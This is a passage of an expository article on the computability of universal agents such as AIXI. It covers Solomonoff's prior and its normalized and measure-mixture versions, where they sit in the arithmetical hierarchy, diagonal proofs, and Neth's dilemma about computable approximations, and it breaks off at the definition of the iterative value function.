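# The computability of universal agents: which priors, value functions and policies can be approximated

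## Universal agents and the degrees of incomputability

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. The model sets no limit on computing time or memory, so one can work out what the best behaviour would be before considering how much computation it requires. The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI combines sequential decision theory, which describes how to act once the probabilities that govern the world are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which provides probabilities to use when they are unknown.

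Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and named its major drawback, which is that it is uncomputable. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, challenged the first claim by showing that AIXI's optimality depends heavily on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The second claim is a theorem, but some uncomputable quantities can still be approximated by an ordinary program that keeps improving its answer and converges on the right one, while others cannot. AIXI's prior, its way of valuing the future and its rule for choosing actions are not all alike in this respect.

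### Actions, percepts and rewards

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment then returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor commands and network packets, the observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

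A policy π maps each history to the next action. An environment ν gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action. The agent does not know the true environment, μ. Multiplying the probabilities step by step yields ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t), the probability that the environment produces the percepts e_1 to e_t if the agent takes the actions a_1 to a_t. Percepts may not depend on future actions, but environments are otherwise almost unrestricted. The theory of universal agents does not assume that the latest observation sums up everything relevant about the past, or that the agent can recover from any mistake, although much of the literature on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) makes one of these assumptions.

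The theory of universal agents assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through actions. Leike notes that this assumption suits a program that plays chess but often fails for a machine that is part of the world it acts in.

An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, so the agent discounts: it multiplies the reward of step t by a number γ_t ≥ 0, and the γ_t have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, γ_t = γ^t for some γ below one. Discounting gives the agent an effective horizon, the number of steps after which all remaining discounted reward is too small to matter at a given precision. With γ = 0.9 and a precision of 1 percent, the horizon is 44 steps. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect, divided by the total discount still to come. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do values. Leike also takes the sets of actions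 and percepts to be finite, and under these assumptions every environment has an optimal policy. (Expected reward has two definitions in this literature, which differ when an interaction can break off; a later section compares them.)

### AIXI in one formula

AIXI does not know μ, so it considers every environment in a very large class, gives each a weight, and plans against the weighted sum. Let h be the history before step t. AIXI's next action is

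$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{\pi:\ \pi(h)=a}\ \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\ \sum_{e_t,\dots,e_k} \gamma_k\, r_k \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_1 \dots e_k \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_k)$$

The innermost sum is the universal mixture ξ, which runs over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, so each extra bit halves ν's weight. The outer sums add up discounted reward over all possible futures, and the two maxima pick the plan with the highest total and then its first action.

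Learning needs no separate mechanism, because the formula includes the percepts already received. Suppose that each percept is a single bit. One environment has a 10-bit description and produces bits by tossing a fair coin, while another has a 30-bit description and produces one fixed pattern. At the start, the coin environment has about a million times the weight of the pattern environment. Each bit that fits the pattern halves the coin environment's weight and leaves the pattern environment's weight unchanged. After 20 such bits the weights are equal, and after 30 the pattern environment has 1,024 times the weight of the coin environment.

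Exploration is implicit too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, that an action likely to reduce AIXI's uncertainty can raise the reward it expects later, so AIXI explores as long as it expects this to increase its reward and then stops. They also note that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average across environments weighted by the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

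### Four degrees of computability

From here on, a quantity is computable if a program can calculate its value to any precision chosen in advance. For example, the square root of two is computable because a program can calculate as many of its digits as requested.

If a machine reads its program from a sequence of fair coin flips, it reads a given program p, |p| bits long, with probability 2^−|p|. The probability that the machine eventually halts is therefore the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs that halt. We can approximate this sum from below by running all programs in parallel: the first program for one step, the first two for two steps, the first three for three steps, and so on. Each time a new program halts, we add its 2^−|p| to a running total. The total never decreases, and it converges to the halting probability because every program that halts does so after finitely many steps. A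 quantity is called lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce rising lower bounds that converge to it, as this one does for the halting probability.

The procedure never shows how close its total is to the true value. Suppose the total is 0.40 and has not changed for a billion steps. Every program still running may run forever, or a two-bit program may halt tomorrow and add 0.25. Now suppose an algorithm could determine, for any n, when the total was less than 2^−n below the true value. From then on, no program of n bits or fewer that was still running could ever halt, because it would add at least 2^−n. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem for programs of every length, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

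Upper semicomputable quantities can instead be approximated by upper bounds that fall toward the true value. The probability that the coin-flip machine runs forever is upper semicomputable. The complexity K is too, because a search through all programs can record the length of the shortest one found so far that produces the required output, and this length is an upper bound on K that falls whenever the search finds a shorter one. Because K can be approximated from above, AIXI's weights 2^−K can be approximated from below.

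The fourth degree is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge to it, though the guesses may move up or down and there is no known time at which they are close. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision", and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives *approximable* as another name for the same property. The halting problem is limit computable because a procedure can guess "no" for as long as the program runs and switch to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no" there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

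Limit computability, the fourth degree, enters the theory of agents through quotients. Predicting a symbol requires a conditional probability, which is the probability of the data so far followed by that symbol, divided by the probability of the data so far. In Solomonoff's theory both probabilities are lower semicomputable, so each can be approximated by lower bounds that never fall, but the quotient of these bounds can move in either direction. Suppose the bounds are 0.10 for the numerator and 0.20 for the denominator, which makes the quotient 0.50. The search then finds programs that print the same data with a different continuation, so the denominator rises to 0.40 and the quotient falls to 0.25. Next it finds programs that print the continuation in question, so both bounds rise by 0.20 and the quotient returns to 0.50. The quotient converges as long as the true denominator is not zero,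 but its values along the way are neither upper nor lower bounds on the answer. In general one cannot do better. A rising denominator with a constant numerator gives falling upper bounds, and a rising numerator with a constant denominator gives rising lower bounds, but a quotient in which both change may have neither. Leike proves that the conditional form of Solomonoff's prior is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

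### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians have a finer scale, which ranks yes-or-no questions by the quantifiers needed to state them. It starts from tests that a program can always finish, such as "does p halt within t steps?", where p is a program. Adding "there exists" gives a Σ1 question, such as "does there exist a t such that p halts within t steps?" Its negation, "is it true for all t that p does not halt within t steps?", is Π1. Questions that can be stated in both forms make up Δ1 and are exactly the decidable ones.

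Each alternation of quantifiers adds a level. "Program p prints infinitely many symbols" is a Π2 statement, because for all n there must exist a time by which p has printed n symbols. Its negation, "Program p eventually falls silent", is Σ2. The statement that there exists a program in a given infinite list that prints forever has one more quantifier and is Σ3. "There exists a list in which every program eventually falls silent", said of a given sequence of such lists, is Σ4. At each level, Δn contains the questions that are both Σn and Πn. Σn and Πn both lie inside Δn+1, and all these inclusions are strict. A problem is Σn-hard if a program can translate every Σn question into an instance of it, so that solving the problem would answer every Σn question.

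The levels can also be described in terms of machines. A halting oracle is an imagined device that answers whether any given program halts. An ordinary computer with such an oracle can decide exactly the Δ2 questions. For Δ3 it needs a stronger oracle, which answers the halting question for machines that have a halting oracle, and for Δ4 it needs one that answers the question for machines with that stronger oracle. The most demanding agent that Leike and Hutter (2015) analyse in *On the Computability of AIXI* is at Δ4, so the theory of universal agents needs no higher level.

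Probabilities and values are real numbers, so Leike and Hutter define the level of a function f as the level of a yes-or-no question: given x and a rational number q, is f(x) greater than q? The following table is adapted from theirs.

| Function f | "f(x) > q" | "f(x) ≤ q" | What a program can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| computable | Δ1 | Δ1 | the value to any named precision |
| lower semicomputable | Σ1 | Π1 | rising lower bounds |
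| upper semicomputable | Π1 | Σ1 | falling upper bounds |
| limit computable | Δ2 | Δ2 | guesses that converge, error unknown |
| Σn-computable, n ≥ 2 | Σn | Πn | rising lower bounds, given an oracle for Σn−1 |
| Πn-computable, n ≥ 2 | Πn | Σn | falling upper bounds, given an oracle for Σn−1 |
| Δn-computable, n ≥ 3 | Δn | Δn | the value to any named precision, given an oracle for Σn−1 |

The first row covers two definitions of "computable". Deciding whether f(x) exceeds q is harder than approximating f(x). Let f(p) be 2^−t if program p halts after exactly t steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running p for n steps gives f(p) to within 2^−n, so f is computable in the sense used above. But deciding whether f(p) > 0 would solve the halting problem, so f is not computable by Leike and Hutter's definition. Wyeth and colleagues find the word ambiguous for this kind of reason and call the weaker property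 *estimable*. The two definitions differ only when f(x) equals q exactly, and the same difference recurs at the higher levels. It is small, but it affects an agent that has to compare two actions of exactly equal value.

### Limit computability as a criterion

Limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary program can approach. Leike and Hutter say that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because a model that isn't would be useless as a guide to practical research. A limit computable model offers what they call an anytime algorithm, a program that one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. Their later journal article, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, reports that AIXI itself is not limit computable, but that versions that settle for slightly less than the best possible value are.

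Genewein and colleagues write that algorithms exist which approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. The result just given rules out a program whose chosen actions converge to those of exact AIXI after every history, so their claim must refer to AIXI's value or to near-optimal versions of the agent.

If a quantity can be approximated in the limit but not computed, a program's guesses converge to it, but no program can bound their error or determine when they are good enough. If one could, the quantity would be computable. This is especially a problem for an agent, because it may have to act before the program's guess at the right action settles, and it cannot undo the action when the guess changes.

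Limit computability does not guarantee that approximations converge quickly. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence, and that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. Limit computability also may not be strictly necessary for a model to be useful. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not translate directly into a recipe for building an engine, and engineers can still learn from a limit they cannot reach. But a model above Δ2 cannot be built by successive approximation, because no algorithm produces a sequence of approximations that converges to it.

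### Semimeasures, and the three agents

AIXI's mixture includes environments that a program can only approximate from below, not just computable ones, because a program must be able to list the mixture's members to approximate it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a program can list all probabilistic programs, but no algorithm can determine which of them define proper probabilities. Some print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another. Excluding these would require solving a halting-type problem, so the mixture includes them.

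Their presence changes the mathematics. A probability measure shares out everything it has: the probabilities of all one-symbol continuations of a string x add up to the probability of x. When a program may fall silent after x, some of the probability goes to no continuation at all. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that permits this,

$$\nu(x) \ \ge\ \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

and the difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at x. In the simplest example that Wyeth and Hutter give, the empty string has probability 1, while 0 and 1 have probability 1/4 each. Half of the total is lost before the first symbol, and from then on nothing more is lost. Another of their examples has an agent in it. The environment pays a reward of 1 for action 1 and a reward of 2 for action 2, but each time the agent takes action 2 the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives.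 With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3.

The loss is also why the error in the lower bounds cannot be determined. Suppose the bounds for the two possible next symbols have reached 0.58 and 0.39. Only 0.03 remains to be assigned, so neither bound can be off by more than that. If the probabilities must sum to one, this remainder shrinks to zero as the bounds rise, and a program can wait until it is smaller than any chosen precision. Every lower semicomputable measure is therefore computable. With a semimeasure, some or all of the 0.03 may never be assigned. The remainder then never shrinks to zero, and there is no way to tell whether the bounds will rise further or are already exact.

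Researchers disagree about what the loss means. Leike and Hutter informally describe it as the environment ending, but say their proofs do not depend on this reading. Others have taken it literally as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating the loss with the chance of death. They consider it equally natural to treat the loss as ignorance about what comes next, a reading that matters when an agent pursues something other than a sum of rewards.

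Semimeasures allow us to distinguish three agents. A policy is optimal for an environment if it attains the highest possible value after every history. AIMU is the optimal agent for a known computable environment μ that is a measure, so the interaction never ends. AINU is the optimal agent for any lower semicomputable environment ν, including those in which the interaction may end. AIXI is the optimal agent for the universal mixture ξ. None of the three names refers to a unique policy, because two actions can tie for the best value and the definition allows the agent to break the tie in any way.

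AIMU knows its environment, so it only has to plan. AIXI has to plan and learn at once, but formally it is also an optimal agent for a single environment, the mixture ξ. Because ξ is lower semicomputable, it belongs to the class of environments it mixes. AIXI is therefore a special case of AINU, and any upper bound on the incomputability of AINU also holds for AIXI. AIXI is not a special case of AIMU, because some programs in the mixture stop producing output and so ξ is not a measure. This means that the results showing AIMU to be less incomputable do not carry over to AIXI.

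## Which versions of Solomonoff's prior can be approximated

The mixture ξ in AIXI's formula extends Solomonoff's prior M, a simpler object that predicts a sequence of symbols and involves no actions. The main obstacles to computing ξ already arise for M. Researchers use four versions of M, which differ in how they treat programs that stop producing output. An ordinary program can approximate two of them, and the other two are one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

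### Four versions of one prior

M(x) is the probability that a universal machine U prints something that begins with the string x when it reads fair coin flips as its program. U is a monotone machine, which means that it reads its input in one direction and cannot erase what it has printed. In symbols,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\ U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where p ranges over the programs that make U print x and contain no bit beyond those U needed to do so. M is also a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and this second form is the one that carries over to ξ.

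Because some programs fall silent, M is only a semimeasure. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a standard Bayesian reason for wanting a proper probability measure instead: someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale M at each step. The normalized prior starts at 1 for the empty string and then follows the rule

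$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa) = M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{\sum_b M(xb)}$$

which keeps the ratios between the possible next symbols and makes their probabilities sum to one.

The measure mixture is more drastic. It removes the weight of every program that will ever fall silent:

$$\overline{M}(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sum_{y\ \text{of length}\ n} M(xy)$$

A program that prints k symbols and then stops contributes nothing to this sum once x and y together are longer than k. The weight that remains at the empty string is less than one, so the fourth version, the normalized measure mixture, multiplies every weight by a constant that brings the empty string's weight back to one.

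For example, a toy machine might have three programs. The first has weight 1/2 and prints 0s forever, the second has weight 1/4 and prints 1s forever, and the third has weight 1/4, prints a single 1 and then stops printing. M gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each as the first symbol. After a 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 1/2 and a 0 no probability. The normalized prior gives the same probabilities for the first symbol, but after a 1 it gives another 1 a probability of 1. The measure mixture excludes the third program, so it gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and 1 a probability of 1/4 as the first symbol, which normalizing turns into 2/3 and 1/3. Calculating either pair requires knowing, before the first symbol appears, that the third program will stop printing.

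### Dominance and convergence

M is worth approximating because of a property called dominance. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν there is a constant w(ν) > 0 such that

$$M(x) \ \ge\ w(\nu)\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

Dominance holds because M is a weighted sum that includes ν and has no negative terms. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates dominance as a limit on how much worse a mixture can predict than any of its members. If a predictor loses −log₂ p bits when it gave probability p to the symbol that came next, its total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. M's total loss therefore exceeds ν's by at most −log₂ w(ν) bits, on every sequence and at every length. For example, if ν has weight 2^−30, M loses at most 30 bits more than ν, even over a million symbols.

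Solomonoff proved a convergence theorem on this basis in 1978. Suppose a computable measure μ generates a sequence of bits, and at each step we square the difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a 1. The expected sum of these squares over all steps is at most K(μ) ln √2, or about 0.35 for each bit in the shortest description of μ. Because the sum is finite, the squares must shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Leike and Hutter add that if a predictor that knows μ makes E errors, one based on M makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

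The normalized prior is never smaller than M, so it dominates everything that M dominates. The measure mixture still dominates every computable measure, because programs that generate a measure print forever with probability one. All four versions therefore learn any computable measure, and the choice between them depends on computability.

### The levels

The following table gives the levels that Leike and Hutter prove. The upper bounds hold for every universal machine. The last column gives the machines for which they show that no lower level is possible.

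| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation | Lower level ruled out for |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable, not computable | limit computable, not Σ1 or Π1 | every universal machine |
| normalized prior | limit computable, not Σ1 or Π1 | limit computable, not Σ1 or Π1 | every universal machine |
| measure mixture | Π2, not limit computable | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | a specially built machine |
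| normalized measure mixture | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | a specially built machine |

The procedure that gives rising lower bounds on the halting probability also works for M(x), if it adds 2^−|p| whenever a program p finishes printing x. The conditional form of M is a quotient of two such quantities, and the normalized prior is a product of finitely many quotients, so both are limit computable. No denominator is zero, because every finite string has a program that prints it.

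The measure mixture involves two nested limits. For each length n, a program can approximate the sum over continuations of that length from below. These sums fall as n grows, because more silent programs drop out. With a halting oracle, a machine could calculate each sum to any precision and use the sums as falling upper bounds. An ordinary program has only rising lower bounds on each sum, and these don't bound the limit from above or below. Apart from the borderline case where the measure mixture equals q exactly, it exceeds q if for every n there exists a time by which the lower bound for length n has passed q, which is a condition of the Π2 form "for all, there exists".

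### The sequence that defeats a computable predictor

Suppose a program could compute M's predictions. A second program could then use it to print a sequence of bits, choosing at each step the bit with the lower probability under M given the sequence so far. Each bit has a conditional probability of at most 1/2, so M assigns the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t. But a program prints this sequence, so by dominance M assigns every initial part of it at least some fixed probability w > 0. These bounds contradict each other once 2^−t is less than w, which happens at step 501 if w is 2^−500, so no program can compute M's predictions.

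A program that computes the probabilities only to a chosen precision, say 0.1, can print the symbol with the lower estimate. That symbol may not be the less likely one, but its true probability is at most 0.6, and 0.6^t also shrinks to zero.

The argument uses no property of M except dominance, so it holds for every universal machine and for the normalized prior too. The normalized prior is moreover a measure, and rising lower bounds or falling upper bounds on a measure would make it computable. It therefore has neither. (Leike and Hutter adapt the same idea to show that AIXI is not computable, a proof that belongs with the choice of actions.)

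The philosopher Hilary Putnam devised the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's project of an inductive logic, a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg reconstructs it as a conflict between two conditions: a universal method of prediction should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. The argument shows that no method meets both. For example, if a predictor gives each bit a probability of 1/2 at every step and the second program settles ties in favour of 0, the sequence that defeats the predictor is 0000…, one of the simplest patterns possible.

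Putnam also wanted the language of an inductive logic to be rich enough for science, which adds to the difficulty. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences in a language that includes arithmetic lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The most natural weakening brings them into the hierarchy but does not make them computable.

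### Why silent programs have to stay in

Solomonoff noted in 1964 that a simpler mixture, which includes only computable measures and leaves out the silent programs, is not computable. Suppose an algorithm could list programs for all computable measures and for nothing else. Another program could then calculate the weighted sum of the list to any precision by adding terms until the remaining weights were negligible. The result would be a computable measure that dominates every computable measure, which the diagonal argument rules out.

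So no algorithm can list programs for all the computable probability measures without also including programs that do not define a full probability measure. This is a stronger result than the undecidability of whether a given program defines one, because a listing algorithm can take any amount of time before including a program and never has to reject one.

Sterkenburg compares this with a basic fact about functions on the natural numbers. No algorithm can list all computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that give an answer for every input, because the function g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would then be computable but differ from every function on the list. This argument fails if the list may include functions that sometimes give no answer, because f_n(n) + 1 is then undefined wherever f_n(n) is. Leonid Levin, who gave Solomonoff's theory its rigorous form, did the same for probabilities by admitting semimeasures.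 An algorithm can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and their weighted sum M is itself one of them.

### The conditional form of M

The diagonal argument does not apply to M itself, but it does apply to the quotient M(xa)/M(x), which a predictor needs. Leike and Hutter use a short proof by Sterkenburg to show that no program can approximate this quotient from below.

Assume that a program can. Rising lower bounds can confirm that a probability exceeds 1/2, but they can never confirm that it does not, so the earlier recipe of printing the less likely symbol no longer works. The new recipe looks for a place where M predicts a 1 and puts a 0 there:

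1. Consider the histories 1, 11, 111 and so on, and calculate lower bounds for the probability of another 1 after each of them, all in parallel.
2. The sequence 111… is computable, so M's predictions converge on it, and one of the bounds must eventually pass 1/2. Stop at that history and append a 0.
3. Repeat from there, with further 1s added to the sequence built so far.

The result is a sequence of blocks of 1s separated by single 0s. A program prints this sequence, so M's probability for the actual next symbol must converge to 1 along it. But at each of the infinitely many 0s, M assigned probability greater than 1/2 to a 1. The assumption is therefore false, again for every universal machine.

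The original proof, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), is longer but shows a weakness of M. It relies on an earlier theorem that there is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet M's probability for the repeated bits does not converge to 1. The convergence theorem does not apply to this sequence because the bits in between follow no computable rule. If the conditional form of M were lower semicomputable, one could build a lower semicomputable semimeasure that uses M's predictions for the odd-numbered bits and copies each of those bits to the next position. M would have to dominate this semimeasure, so the product of M's probabilities for the repeated bits would stay above some positive constant. But this product shrinks to zero on the theorem's sequence, so the conditional form of M cannot be lower semicomputable.

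The same difficulty affects the definition of an environment. If the definition requires only that a program can approximate the probability of the next percept from below, an algorithm can list all environments by running every candidate rule and ignoring any increase that would push the total for the next percept above one. The weighted sum of these environments gives lower semicomputable probabilities to whole sequences of percepts, since a product of rising bounds also rises. But the mixture's probabilities for the next percept are quotients, and they are not lower semicomputable, because the environments include one for every computable sequence and the proof with the blocks of 1s therefore applies. The mixture thus fails the condition that all its members meet. The theory of universal agents avoids this by placing the requirement on the probability of the whole sequence of percepts,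 which is why ξ belongs to its own class.

Sterkenburg shows that there is also no universal predictor among the limit computable ones. A machine with a halting oracle can compute any limit computable predictor, so it can also construct a sequence that defeats that predictor, and this sequence is itself limit computable. Together, the two diagonal proofs rule out a universal predictor at every level of the hierarchy. He concludes that no universal method of prediction exists. M still meets the weaker goal of learning every computable measure, but its own predictions are outside the class of sequences and measures it is guaranteed to learn.

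### The measure mixture and a Π2 question

To show that the measure mixture is not limit computable, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine U′ for which it would answer a question above that level. One suitable question is whether the nth program in some standard list prints infinitely many symbols. Told for this case, the machine works as follows:

- If the input is 1^{n+1}0, which stands for n + 1 ones followed by a zero, U′ prints the same string. It then runs the nth program and prints a further 0 each time that program prints a symbol.
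- If the input begins with 00, U′ runs an ordinary universal machine U on the rest of it.
- If the input begins with 01, U′ does the same but flips every bit of the output.

The last two rules make U′ universal and also symmetric, because every output they produce has a mirror image of equal weight. Only the first rule breaks the symmetry. It adds the weight of one input, 2^−(n+2), to the string 1^{n+1}0 and adds nothing to its mirror image 0^{n+1}1. In the measure mixture this weight counts only if the output never ends, so

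$$\overline{M}(1^{n+1}0)-\overline{M}(0^{n+1}1)=\begin{cases}2^{-(n+2)} & \text{if program } n \text{ prints forever}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For n = 3 the difference is either 1/32 or 0. If the measure mixture were limit computable, an algorithm could produce values that converge to this difference and eventually stay on one side of 1/64. Guessing "prints forever" whenever the current value is above 1/64 would then converge to the right answer, and the same method would work for every program. But whether a program prints forever is a Π2 question that is not limit computable. M avoids this problem because the program contributes the full 1/32 to M(11110) whether or not it prints anything more.

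Normalizing the measure mixture multiplies the difference by a constant greater than one, so the same threshold works. Because the normalized mixture is a measure, if it could be approximated from above or from below with a halting oracle, it could also be computed with that oracle. It can't be, so it is neither Σ2 nor Π2.

The proof depends on the symmetry of U′, which an arbitrary universal machine may lack. Leike and Hutter expect the result to hold for every universal machine, but they list the general case as an open question. They have not ruled out a universal machine whose measure mixture is limit computable.

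The normalized prior is the better choice. It also assigns proper probabilities and learns every computable measure, and an ordinary program can approximate it. The normalization corrects one step at a time for programs that produce no further output, so approximating it doesn't require predicting which programs will stop.

### Conditioning when the joint distribution is computable

Conditional probabilities under M are hard to compute because M itself is. But the conditional distribution of one random variable given another can be uncomputable even when their joint distribution is computable, as Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) showed by constructing such a pair in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*.

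The first variable, N, is a whole number, with small numbers more likely than large ones. The second, X, is a real number between 0 and 1. A program generates X by running the Nth Turing machine and producing one binary digit of X per step. While the machine runs, each digit is a fair coin flip. If the machine halts, the next digit is 0 with probability 2/3, and all later digits are fair again. The program can produce as many digits as requested, so the joint distribution of N and X is computable.

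Now suppose X is known and we want the probability of each value of N. If the Nth machine never halts, X has a uniform density of 1. If it halts at step k, the density alternates between 4/3 and 2/3 on strips of width 2^−(k+1). A density that looks uniform at one resolution may have strips at a finer one, so knowing that it is uniform at every resolution would mean knowing that the machine never halts. Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program can compute the conditional distribution on any set of X-values with a total probability above 5/6. The conditional distribution is also uncomputable in a smoothed version of the construction, where the conditional probabilities are infinitely differentiable.

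These results rule out a general algorithm for conditioning. Researchers had hoped for one in probabilistic programming, where a user describes a random process and the system works out the conditional probabilities. For any program meant to output true facts about conditional distributions, Ackerman and colleagues show how to rewrite the description of a given distribution so that the program outputs nothing informative about it.

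The problem seldom arises in ordinary statistical practice, and they give conditions that explain why. Conditioning is computable if the observation takes discrete values that each have positive probability. A program can then draw samples from the joint distribution and keep only those that match the observation. Conditioning is also computable if the observation has a bounded, computable density given the unknown quantity. This covers measurements with independent random error, provided the error has such a density, because the error blurs strips narrower than its own spread.

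The universal agents described so far fall under the discrete case, because their percepts come from a finite set and the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. If such an agent knew that its environment was a particular computable measure, it could compute the conditional probabilities after any history that can occur. M's predictions are therefore incomputable only because M itself is. An agent that observed exact real numbers would also face the problem described by Ackerman and colleagues.

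### Neth's dilemma

Limit computability means that a program can approximate M, but a working predictor has to stop the approximation at some point. Neth argues that stopping removes one of the main defences of Solomonoff's prior.

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten 0s, a prior based on one machine may predict another 0 because "print 0 forever" has a short program on that machine, while a prior based on a different machine may predict a 1 because the program that prints ten 0s followed by 1s is shorter there. Defenders reply that the choice does not matter in the long run. Universal machines can simulate one another, so each prior dominates the other up to a constant. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the (normalized) priors' predictions then converge with probability one as data accumulate.

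Defenders answer the objection that no one can compute M by proposing a computable approximation, for example one that cuts off the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the appeal to convergence. Putnam's argument shows that any computable approximation that is a probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give zero to different sequences, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem then no longer guarantees that they converge. Neth also uses a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which says that if one prior gives positive probability to something that the other rules out, it also gives positive probability to the event that shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

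For example, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip, while another gives probability 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to a sequence of all 0s. If the data are 0000…, the second predictor's probability that the next bit is 0 approaches 1, while the first's stays at 1/2. Before seeing any data, the second predictor assigned probability 1/2 to the sequence that produces this disagreement.

Neth considers the reply that a reasoner could hold the exact prior and use the approximation only to report it, as one uses 3.14 to report π. He answers that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only computable priors, so it is unclear what would make it true that the agent holds the exact prior.

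The extent of the dilemma depends on which limit one takes. If the history stays fixed and computing time grows, any two programs that approximate the same M converge to the same prediction, by the definition of limit computability. If the computing time follows a fixed schedule and the history grows, they may disagree forever. Allowing more time at later steps does not help, because a predictor that computes for 2^t steps at time t is still computable and therefore fails to predict some computable sequence. Sterkenburg makes the same point about deciding when to stop computing. If a program can make that decision, the method is computable and therefore not universal; otherwise, the method cannot be carried out in practice.

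Convergence still holds on a narrower class of data. If two predictors mix the same computable list of computable measures, such as all those that a program can calculate within a given time bound, but give them different positive weights, they assign probability zero to the same events. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies, and their predictions converge despite the different weights. They may not converge if the lists differ. Neth anticipates this approach and objects that it excludes some computable sequences in advance, whereas Solomonoff's prior was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability. The objection is correct, but the added assumption can be mild, since a predictor that mixes everything computable within a time bound can fail only on data that take longer than the bound to generate. Speed priors, which penalize programs for long running times, also rely on an assumption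 about computing time.

The dilemma therefore refutes the claim that a predictor someone actually runs could inherit M's universality. It is a weaker objection to the claim that such a predictor could agree with M on a large, stated class of environments, although anyone who makes that claim has to argue for the class.

Sterkenburg accepts Neth's argument and adds that the advice to approximate M has almost no content. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that emulates only that predictor within the chosen time bound, so the predictor counts as an approximation to that machine's prior. One would therefore have to defend a particular machine and a particular way of cutting off the computation. Such a defence looks to him like an argument for a particular inductive bias, the kind of restrictive assumption that every practical learning method makes. Fixing the machine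 does make the approximations less arbitrary, because for every history they must converge to a single value. But a predictor in use always stops at a finite stage, and convergence does not constrain what it predicts there.

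## Two definitions of the value function and their computability

An agent uses its prior to calculate each policy's expected reward. If the interaction never ends, expected discounted reward has one meaning. But AIXI's mixture includes programs that may stop producing output, so its definition of value needs a rule for rewards received before the interaction ends. The recursive value, V, includes these rewards, and the iterative value, W, excludes them. The choice between them affects which actions are optimal and whether an ordinary program can approximate the value at all.

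### The two formulas

Let h be the history before step t, and let Γ_t be the total discount still to come, γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …. The policy π chooses the actions, and ν(e_t…e_k | h) is the probability that the next percepts are e_t to e_k. The recursive value is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\ \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\ \sum_{e_t,\dots,e_k}\gamma_k\, r_k\ \nu(e_t\dots e_k\mid h)$$

Each reward r_k is weighted by the probability of the percepts up to and including step k, so nothing that happens after step k affects its contribution. AIXI's formula, given earlier, uses this value. The name comes from the Bellman equation, which obtains the value at one step from the values one step later:

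$$V_\nu^\pi(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\ \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h)\,\bigl(\gamma_t\, r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}\,V_\nu^\pi(h a_t e_t)\bigr)$$

The iterative value is older. It is Definition 5.30 in Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

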